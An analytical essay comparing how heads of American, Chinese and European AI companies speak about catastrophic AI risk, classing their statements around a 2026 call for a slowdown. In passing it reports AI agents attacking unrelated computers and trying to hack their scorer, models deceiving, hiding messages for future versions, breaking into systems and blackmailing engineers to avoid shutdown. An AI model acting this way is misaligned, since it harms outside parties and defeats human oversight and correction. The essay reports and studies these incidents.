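# Are American AI lab leaders, rather than Chinese executives, the exception in talking about catastrophe?

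## What is being compared, and how a statement is classed

Several heads of leading American AI companies have said publicly that the technology they build could kill everyone. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted by Capital Brief, that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given the same warning for over a decade, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. Heads of Chinese AI companies seldom talk this way. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed him. Senior executives in China's AI sector have generally not called for slowing down as a safety measure,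 according to Bloomberg reporting carried in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

Most commentary in English treats China as the case that needs explaining. In March 2026, The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) offered three explanations for the apparent lack of "doomers", an informal word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. AI already helps Chinese people in daily life, the government promotes it and may be silencing pessimists, and fast modernisation has left people at ease with upheaval. But the article is mostly about policymakers and the public (which is far more optimistic than Americans in surveys), and it mentions company heads only in passing. A second New York Times article, published after Amodei's essay and reprinted as The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), kept the same framing, placing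 the nightmare in Silicon Valley and saying that Beijing would simply pull the plug. In *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) asked whether China was writing the same essays as the American laboratories and answered no. He put fourteen voices on AI risk into one table, four of them Chinese.

That answer may well be right, but a comparison of only two countries can't show which one is unusual. Some people reverse the question. In the Chinese commentary *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, Zhou (2026) treats the American talk of doom as the puzzle and explains it as a struggle over who gets to define danger and write the rules. In Europe, AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* does much the same. Such claims about motive need their own evidence. The important choice at this stage is the reference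 class, meaning the group against which we judge whether a person or country is unusual. A quiet Chinese chief executive looks strange next to Altman and Amodei, but might not next to the heads of AI companies in Paris, Tokyo, Seoul or Bengaluru.

### Two explanations

The constraint explanation is that Chinese executives hold back because of political limits on what they can say. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang, who describes the quiet Chinese debate as "control, not consent", gives the fullest version. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that the Chinese state reserves the largest questions about AI for itself, and that founders have learned from the fate of others not to look independent. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, vanished from public view after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company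 Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta. These cases make founders' caution understandable, but neither began with a remark about AI catastrophe, so the claim that founders would otherwise warn about it still needs support.

According to the norm explanation, Chinese executives are about as quiet on catastrophe as most AI company heads outside a few American laboratories. One possible reason is that their companies are behind in the race. Some engineers at top Chinese laboratories think of the apocalypse as distant because they still trail the Americans by months or more, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried in Mint, *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). If that is the reason, we would expect to hear the same from trailing companies in any country.

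A little arithmetic separates the two. Let U be the share of heads of American frontier laboratories who warn, C the share of Chinese company heads who do, and O the share in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. The gap that people notice is U − C, and it splits into two parts:

U − C = (U − O) + (O − C)

Only the second part, O − C, could reflect something specific to China. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 80% of the American group warn of catastrophe, compared with 10% of the heads outside both countries and none in China. Then 70 points of the 80-point gap between the American and Chinese groups come from the difference between the Americans and the heads outside both countries. Chinese censorship cannot explain that difference.

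The companies used to measure O should resemble the Chinese ones in size and in distance from the frontier, and they often don't. A founder may also have neither the wish nor the freedom to warn, in which case the constraint is real but lifting it would change nothing. A low O would therefore show only that Chinese executives' quietness is weak evidence that they are constrained. It would not show that they speak freely.

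### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Job losses, bias and disinformation don't count, however serious, because nearly every company head anywhere will talk about them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, usually to suit their own plans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

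A frontier laboratory is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. A follower firm also builds general models, but they trail the most capable ones. A follower can become a frontier laboratory by catching up. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Shanghai's World AI Conference of July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes Chinese models as approaching the frontier. Many followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

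### The five classes

Every company head's record on catastrophe at a given date falls into one of five classes. The examples are invented.

- A warning presents AI catastrophe as a serious possibility that calls for action. "These systems could end human life, and governments should limit how fast we build them."
- An acknowledgement grants the possibility without pressing it. "Nobody can rule out a disaster, but that isn't what keeps our engineers busy."
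- A deferral assigns the danger to a later time or to more advanced firms. "Ask the Americans. Our models are too weak to frighten anyone."
- A dismissal treats the danger as unreal, or as something people raise for other motives. "Killer AI is a story for scaring off competitors."
- Silence means that a search in the speaker's own language finds no statement on catastrophe. A chief executive gives forty interviews in Korean about chips, hiring and exports, and the subject never comes up.

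How dramatic a statement sounds does not determine its class. At a conference in 2015, Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken alone, that is an acknowledgement, because he granted the possibility in alarming terms but asked for nothing. The more soberly worded statement he signed in 2023 is a warning, because it called for making the risk a global priority. Huawei's chairman Eric Xu provided a real example of deferral six days after Amodei's essay, when he said that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

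"Quietness" means giving no warnings, whether through silence, deferral or talk of ordinary risks only. It does not include dismissal, though news reports often blur the two. In September 2026 the American broadcaster CNBC asked Chinese companies about Silicon Valley's warnings. Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent declined to comment, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*, a German account of the CNBC report. Ray Von, head of the start-up OpenPie, called the debate overblown. A Swedish account, Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar*, describes China as silent about AI risks in its headline. But it also quotes a founder, Renjie Guo, who thinks it is no coincidence that American companies began issuing warnings once Chinese companies had built superior AI. Von and Guo dismissed the warnings, so they do not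 count as quiet.

Dismissal and silence need separate classes because they are evidence of different things. Someone who dismisses the danger has taken a public position on it, while someone who is silent may fear the authorities, be following a press officer's advice, never have thought about the matter, or never have been asked. Counting them together would mix people who disagree with Amodei with people whose views are unknown. China's foreign ministry answered the American calls with the word "fearmongering", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports, so a Chinese founder who dismisses them is on politically safe ground. His words are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of what he believes than the same words from a founder in France.

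A company that declines one request for comment may still have spoken about AI safety elsewhere. Z.ai declined to comment to CNBC, but its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would invest in what he called "extreme safety governance", according to the Wall Street Journal story in Mint.

### Rules of comparison

A company head is the chief executive, or a chairman or founder who actually runs the company. This definition excludes many of the most outspoken people on both sides. Jacob Coxon was an employee, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that drew over 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Gao Wen, who rejected the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a state advisory committee (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*,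 2026), but does not run a company.

Chief scientists are hard to class. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* introduces Tang Jie as chief scientist of Zhipu, the older name of Z.ai, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published an essay on the dangers of AI. Both are influential in their companies, but neither is chief executive. A comparison that includes one has to include the other and label both as chief scientists.

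Chip makers and investors also need a label. Nvidia's head Jensen Huang, who answered the slowdown call by arguing that speed and safety are compatible, sells processors to the laboratories, so a slowdown would reduce his orders. Investors' statements partly reflect their holdings. These statements are useful, but a country will look more relaxed if its best-known speaker sells chips rather than trains models, for reasons that may have nothing to do with national attitudes. Xu gets the label because Huawei makes chips as well as models. Von gets a different label because OpenPie builds tools that companies use to apply AI to their internal data. Country is assigned by ownership, so Google DeepMind counts as American, although its headquarters are in London and Hassabis is British.

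Warnings about misuse should be classed separately from warnings about loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed in 2023, distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control". Misuse can be catastrophic, for instance if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. But it is consistent to fear powerful AI "in the wrong hands" and to want to build it faster so that the right hands get there first. Amodei makes a claim of this kind when he writes that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world. That reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because an AI system that nobody can stop is dangerous whoever built it. Counting an American's fear of losing control and a foreign executive's fear of hackers as the same warning would hide this difference.

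Dates matter because people change their tone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) traces Altman from "lights out for all of us" in 2023 to a 2025 essay in which the transition to far more powerful AI would feel "impressive but manageable". A year later he endorsed a slowdown. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also described a significant shift within two years in how China's AI ecosystem views and discusses safety. If Altman in 2023 is compared with a Chinese founder in 2025, part of the difference is due to the dates, since Altman in 2025 would look much closer to the founder.

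### What earlier compilations can and cannot show

Akash Wasil of Georgetown University and the independent researcher Tim Durgin made the best-known collection of such statements from the two countries, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). They started by searching for the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, which led them to further keywords such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend). They searched in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and Durgin translated whatever had no English version. For China, they gave priority to government officials and to people at leading universities who advise the government, and for the United States, to policymakers and to testimony before bodies such as Congress.

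Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, would by default end in catastrophe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. Professors, at least, can therefore discuss the subject in China, so a blanket ban can't explain why executives there don't. Well-placed academics may still be allowed to say things that entrepreneurs are not.

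The compilation doesn't show how often executives warn, though, because that would require knowing how many company heads were checked as well as how many warned. Wasil and Durgin call their search "semi-structured" and don't claim it is complete. They looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risk and did not set out to describe the debate over how likely it is, so a person who had said nothing, or had scoffed, would not appear. Company heads were not their main target either. Amodei is the only one they quote. The absence of Chinese company heads might mean that they had said nothing, or only that the search leaned towards officials and professors.

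Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did a more systematic study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They coded 44 American and Chinese documents line by line in the original languages, and two of them independently judged each case of overlap. But those documents are laws, standards, white papers and model release papers, and what a company's lawyers and engineers put into a white paper is a poor guide to what its founder would say when speaking in public.

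Executives may have made statements that a search in English doesn't find. Tang Jie's talk at AGI-Next, a gathering of Chinese laboratory leaders, is available to English readers because ChinaTalk translated it, but many other talks are never translated. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, draws on over 60 mainland media sources that discuss just four Western essays on advanced AI. People who read only English would hardly know about this discussion. The coverage often avoided US-China competition and Communist Party control, which supports the constraint explanation. Because American lab leaders speak English, the bias mostly affects everyone else, and a careless search makes them, including Japanese and Korean executives, look quieter than they are.

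Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina that 可控, "controllable", has long been a stock word of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Counting every use of it as concern about runaway AI would overstate how many Chinese officials have voiced that concern. The term closer to the AI safety sense is 失控, "loss of control". Xi Jinping used it in his speech to the July conference, in what Arcesati calls his first known mention of such risks specific to AI.

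Company heads in many countries responded within weeks to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which makes their responses useful to compare. Because they were all responding to the same event at about the same time, differences between the responses depend less on what each person was asked, and when.

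## The United States: laboratory heads who warn and technology chiefs who do not

Nearly all the American warnings come from four men, the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories. On Saturday 12 September 2026 they all backed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei published an essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. All four had warned of catastrophe before, but Amodei had recently thought slowing down was impossible, and Altman's tone had varied for a decade.

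### Before the call

Musk asked for a slowdown long before Amodei did. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and many technology leaders disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei was one of them, and in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) he still holds that slowing down made little sense in 2023.

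Amodei's work on AI risk goes back to 2016, as he recalls in the sequel to that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In January 2026 he warned in a 38-page essay of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He still thought then that slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In June he argued that government should block dangerous models and wrote, after Anthropic released its powerful model Mythos, that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). When he later called for a slowdown, the French magazine Le Grand Continent pointed out the reversal the same day, in an introduction by Puel (2026), *Dario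 Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei's statements therefore count as warnings throughout 2026, although the remedy he proposed changed.

Altman's warnings have been less consistent. After his end-of-the-world remark in 2015 and the extinction statement in 2023, he described a "manageable" transition in a 2025 essay. That November, OpenAI published a post, which Altman shared, about "potentially catastrophic" risks. The company wanted nobody to deploy AI that can improve itself until there were proven ways to control it, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*. Sharing a company post commits him to less than writing one would, but his milder period seems to have lasted only months, so judging him by the essay alone would understate how strongly he has warned.

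Hassabis, who runs a London laboratory for an American owner, also signed in 2023. In a July 2026 essay he warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than researchers' understanding of them. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, lists the dangers Hassabis had in mind: cyber, biological and nuclear risks, and systems that act more independently and improve themselves. Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release.

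### What Amodei argued

Amodei says two developments changed his mind about slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Without being asked to, the agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the program that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a much more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked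 computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast is milder than the claim that AI could kill everyone. A botnet could do very expensive damage without causing mass death, and the loss of control would be lasting only if people could never remove the botnet. The essay is still a warning, because Amodei calls loss of control over AI a serious risk, expects the potential damage to grow as the systems become more capable, and asks for action. The forecast will also be hard to check when its period ends in September 2027. It describes what a swarm could do without adequate safeguards, so an uneventful year wouldn't refute it.

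Amodei argues that extra time would help because researchers now have something to study. He writes that trying to solve the alignment problems of 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how these faults arise. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He wants companies to keep training and improving their models, but to take long enough over each to make it safe and have outsiders confirm it.

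His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside testers ongoing access of the kind an employee has. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is his example of who might do it. The testers check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and look at how models are trained as well as at the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
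- Coordination among companies in democratic countries, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such things, so Amodei wants the government's help, including waivers from antitrust rules.
- Global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei expects it to be hard to verify that everyone complies.

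### China and chips

Amodei wants to slow down and stay ahead of China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he believes democracies need to keep their lead, and that he acknowledges the lead limits how far they can slow down. For illustration, if American companies were nine months ahead, losing six months to safety work would leave them three months ahead. Losing twelve would put them three months behind, at least if Chinese companies kept up their speed with less American work to learn from.

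American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced processors out of China. In the November sequel, Amodei describes his third step as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two goals are compatible from his side, since fewer chips in China should mean a longer American lead and more room to slow down. The offer is an odd one for Beijing, though, because the people asking it to cooperate on safety also want to keep it behind.

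Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those things, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Even if Bauschard is right about China, Amodei's warning about loss of control still stands.

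### What the other three signed up to

The endorsements were short and differed from one another. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. A day later he disagreed with Amodei on one point, writing that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting.

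Musk, who had been a vocal critic of Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". He also reshared a July interview with The Economist in which he had suggested that AI companies let competitors examine their models before release. Hassabis said that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through, and he mentioned his standards body again.

None of the three mentions China or chips in the remarks The Indian Express quotes, so the quotes do not show that they adopted the whole plan. Only Altman made a specific commitment. Musk's three words would be weak evidence on their own, but they count as a warning here because he was endorsing a text that warns and had signed the 2023 letter himself.

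Altman went further on 14 September, writing that AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI or if power ended up in the hands of a single person or company. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) recounts that post and adds that Altman reportedly repeated the message about human control at the United Nations Security Council. He and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September. China has a permanent seat there, so they were addressing one of the governments that Amodei's third step depends on, as well as their own.

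### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published new proposals within hours of each other. Altman's, written with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, contains the stronger claim about danger. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, whereas the usual worry is about systems with aims their makers didn't intend. If so, people would have to solve alignment and also decide how much smarter than themselves they want AI to become. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," Altman wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

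The essay also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control, a line quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That is a much stronger warning than "manageable". But Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI for science, medicine and cyber defence.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ for models. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's numbers,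 because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* collects these objections and adds that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be set, who would verify it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

Amodei instead wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. A company that had built a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that no incident prompted the delay and that smaller research runs continue. Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and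 undesirable, but writes that he would change his mind if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Company heads who don't warn

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the clearest opponent, and he attacked the warnings both before and after the slowdown call. At a conference in San Francisco in September, he suggested that AI laboratories stressed security because they were about to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Later that month he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible. *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, in Financial Express, reports his view that the companies asking for a slowdown wanted relief from existing laws. The headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, gives his opinion of their motives. By 23 September he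 had told an audience at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that there had been "enough predictions" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*).

Taken literally, the zero applies only to 2030, and many people who worry about AI would put the danger later. But Huang has not limited himself to that date. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show, he rejected the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% or more. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. He has a point, which also applies to his own 10%, but a confident zero needs more support than a rough guess that the risk isn't negligible. Huang,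 in any case, dismisses the danger as unreal and attributes the warnings to other motives.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft is harder to classify. On 13 September he backed Amodei's proposals for independent auditors and called for mechanisms that would make the effort "more than just talk". By backing measures against a danger, he acknowledged that it might exist, but the quoted passages don't mention extinction or loss of control. Most of his post was about spreading AI's benefits faster and more widely, helping open-source models thrive, and letting companies keep control of their own knowledge without depending on a single supplier. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was more specific. He discussed an incident in which OpenAI found that a model had tampered with its own written reasoning to leave messages for a later version of itself. One could argue that Suleyman should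 count as a laboratory head if Hassabis does, since Hassabis also works for a large technology company, but this would make little difference because an account of one incident does not amount to a warning of catastrophe.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has softened his opposition to warnings about AI. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", close to Huang's wording nine years later. In his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. This acknowledges risk at most, since "safety concerns" could mean almost anything. The letter also predates the slowdown call by more than a year, so it can't be read as a response to it.

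An Amazon spokesperson told Financial Express that the company doesn't see "a choice between progress and safety" and releases models only after rigorous testing. Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown. This statement of company policy doesn't show what its chief executive thinks about catastrophe, so he remains unclassified. The head of Apple is also unclassified. The Indian Express quotes nobody from Apple in its survey of reactions, but one newspaper's survey is far from enough to conclude that he has said nothing.

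Some heads of smaller companies objected to who would be in charge. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, said a few laboratories couldn't solve AI safety behind closed doors. He did not reject the plan, and Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, was far more hostile and called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Neither man's remark shows whether he thinks catastrophe is possible.

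### The president's response

President Donald Trump sided with Huang. He said "very negative forces" were behind exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. He opposed a slowdown because he said the United States must stay ahead of China, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman jokingly replied, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

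The government has supported some safety measures. In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Meta and Nvidia signed too, so signing doesn't show that a company's head warns about catastrophe. Amodei has also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejects the slowdown itself, and the four laboratory heads openly contradict him on that.

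Huang, by contrast, is one of Trump's close allies. He has successfully lobbied for permission to sell some chips to China, the trade that Amodei wants to restrict. When Huang resigned on 12 November amid a personal scandal, Trump urged Nvidia's board to take him back, and it did so on 23 November (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). An American executive who dismisses the danger is therefore in a comfortable political position, much like a Chinese one, and a wish to agree with the president does not explain Altman's and Amodei's warnings.

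### How many warn

The table gives the most recent statement described above for each person, with earlier classes where the record shows them.

| Head | Company | Earlier record | Statement classed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Warning, January 2026, but against slowing down | 30 November 2026: a law to govern the pace of AI | Warning |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Acknowledgement, 2015; warning, 2023; milder in 2025 | 30 November 2026: limits on superintelligence | Warning |
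| Elon Musk | xAI | Warning, 2023 | 12 September 2026: "Dario is right" | Warning |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Warning, 2023 and July 2026 | 12 September 2026: the essay's direction is correct | Warning |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Not traced | 13 September 2026: supports auditors, wants benefits spread | Acknowledgement |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Dismissal, 2017 | July 2025: superintelligence raises new safety concerns | Acknowledgement at most |
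| Jensen Huang | Nvidia (chips) | Dismissal, September 2026 | October 2026: predictions of catastrophe aren't scientific | Dismissal |
| Chief executive | Amazon | Not traced | None of his own; a spokesperson answered in September 2026 | Unclassed |
| Chief executive | Apple | Not traced | None found | Unclassed |

Four of the nine warn of catastrophe, or three of eight without Hassabis. These nine are the most prominent names in the industry, and the share might well be much lower if the list included the heads of the hundreds of American companies that build products on other people's models.

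The four who warn are better described as frontier laboratory heads than as Americans. All four run companies that Berkowitz counts among the biggest laboratories, and none of the other five is known to have warned. U, the share of American frontier laboratory heads who warn, is four out of four, or four out of five (80%) if Meta counts as a frontier laboratory. The group is so small that one or two such classification decisions can change the result.

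The American evidence can't show whether the heads of frontier laboratories elsewhere would also warn about AI, because all four laboratories discussed here have American owners. Being a laboratory head also doesn't yet explain why someone warns. Musk was warning about AI, and Amodei was studying its risks, years before either ran a frontier laboratory. Running one may have given them reasons to warn, or people who already worried about AI may have been unusually keen to build it themselves.

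## Europe: Mistral and other firms that reject the warnings

Mistral is the European company most like the Chinese laboratories. It started in Paris in 2023 and builds large language models, many of them open-weight. In May 2026 it was the only company in the European Union with competitive language models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases*. Like most Chinese companies, it trails the American frontier, but its co-founder and chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is free to say in public that AI could kill everyone. Journalists have asked him about that possibility several times, and he keeps answering that it is nonsense.

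### What Mensch has said since 2023

In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Mensch objected to rules for general-purpose models. In a post that appears in French in FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique sur la réglementation*, he compared such rules to regulating the programming language C because people can write malware in it. He found the talk of "systemic risks" ill-defined and, at that stage, very philosophical. He argued that it assumed exponential progress, while research on scaling (how models improve as companies add computing power) predicted diminishing returns. He agreed that the discussion should keep pace with the technology, so at this early point he was closer to deferring the question than dismissing it.

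Mensch was blunter in April 2024, when he told The New York Times that talk of AGI was "about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he didn't believe in it. Hogg (2024) pointed out in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* that Mensch was also asking for light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his scepticism.

On 20 February 2026, Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that talk of extreme risks from AI was mostly a distraction tactic. Amodei had just published his long January essay, and Altman had suggested at the AI summit in New Delhi an international body for AI modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. In Le Monde's English account of the interview, Mensch said extreme risks were "still science fiction". He said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea adds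 that he called tools such as ChatGPT and Grok potential instruments of thought control, and noted that they belong to the same people who talk about extreme risks.

Mensch hadn't believed in AGI in 2024, but by May his view had changed a great deal, and Mistral announced that it was now working on AGI. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said that AGI or superintelligence would probably appear "very soon" and that Europe must therefore have access to it, according to Clubic's *Le patron de Mistral répond au pape sur la guerre de l’Europe*. Mensch's view of the danger had hardly changed. When a reporter from the news agency AFP asked him whether such an AI might escape control and endanger humanity, he replied that this made "strictly no sense", because Mistral always deploys its systems where people can unplug them (Boursorama's *IA et défense* (2026)). The same day he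 told journalists that some fear of AI was natural but that it would be fine, as HotNews' *Șeful celei mai importante companii de AI din Europa respinge criticile papei* reports.

On 29 September, two and a half weeks after Amodei's slowdown call, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Mistral had no plans to slow down. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not met its safety standards (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mensch also granted that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and said companies needed systems to contain them. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* interprets his position as accepting that the problem exists but rejecting a general slowdown as the answer.

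Mensch went back to dismissing the risk outright on France Inter on 8 October. He said the theory that AI could destroy humanity "doesn't mean anything" and was "absolutely not the major risk that we see today". Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* has the original French. The second remark alone would allow for a small risk now or a large one later, but it is a dismissal when read with the first and with his "science fiction" remark in February.

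### His claims about risk

Mensch tends to combine claims about risk with claims about motive. He says that catastrophe is unreal, that operators can switch AI off, and that concentration of power is the danger to worry about. Evidence can count for or against these claims about risk, whoever makes them. He also says that warnings help the biggest companies, which is a claim about motive. His charge of negligence involves both, since it explains what caused the recent incidents and why his rivals are talking about safety.

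In 2023 he based his claim that catastrophe is unreal on an expectation of diminishing returns. In October 2026 he credited a "technological leap" in Mistral's new model, Large 4, to training it with far more computing power, and boasted that it could work on its own for hours. His account doesn't refute the forecast of diminishing returns, but it makes that forecast a weak reason for calm. Calling catastrophe "science fiction" isn't much of a reason either, because it only means that catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

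Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports both estimates. They are personal judgements, and Mensch may reasonably think them too high. But to call the idea of AI escaping control meaningless, he needs an argument that the chance is close to zero. In 2026 he has relied on the argument that people can switch AI off.

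#### The off switch

AI "is still software", Mensch said on France Inter. It runs on physical machines that their operators can disconnect, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports. The record so far supports his view, because none of this year's known incidents left behind a system that nobody could stop.

An off switch only helps, though, if somebody notices the trouble in time. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It then searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found a fourth case, from January, according to TecnoAndroid. Nobody could have stopped that one at the time, because nobody knew about it. A more capable system might also try to keep its operators from finding out or from acting. Hinton argues that current models already show the beginnings of this, having tried to blackmail engineers to avoid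 being shut down (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025)).

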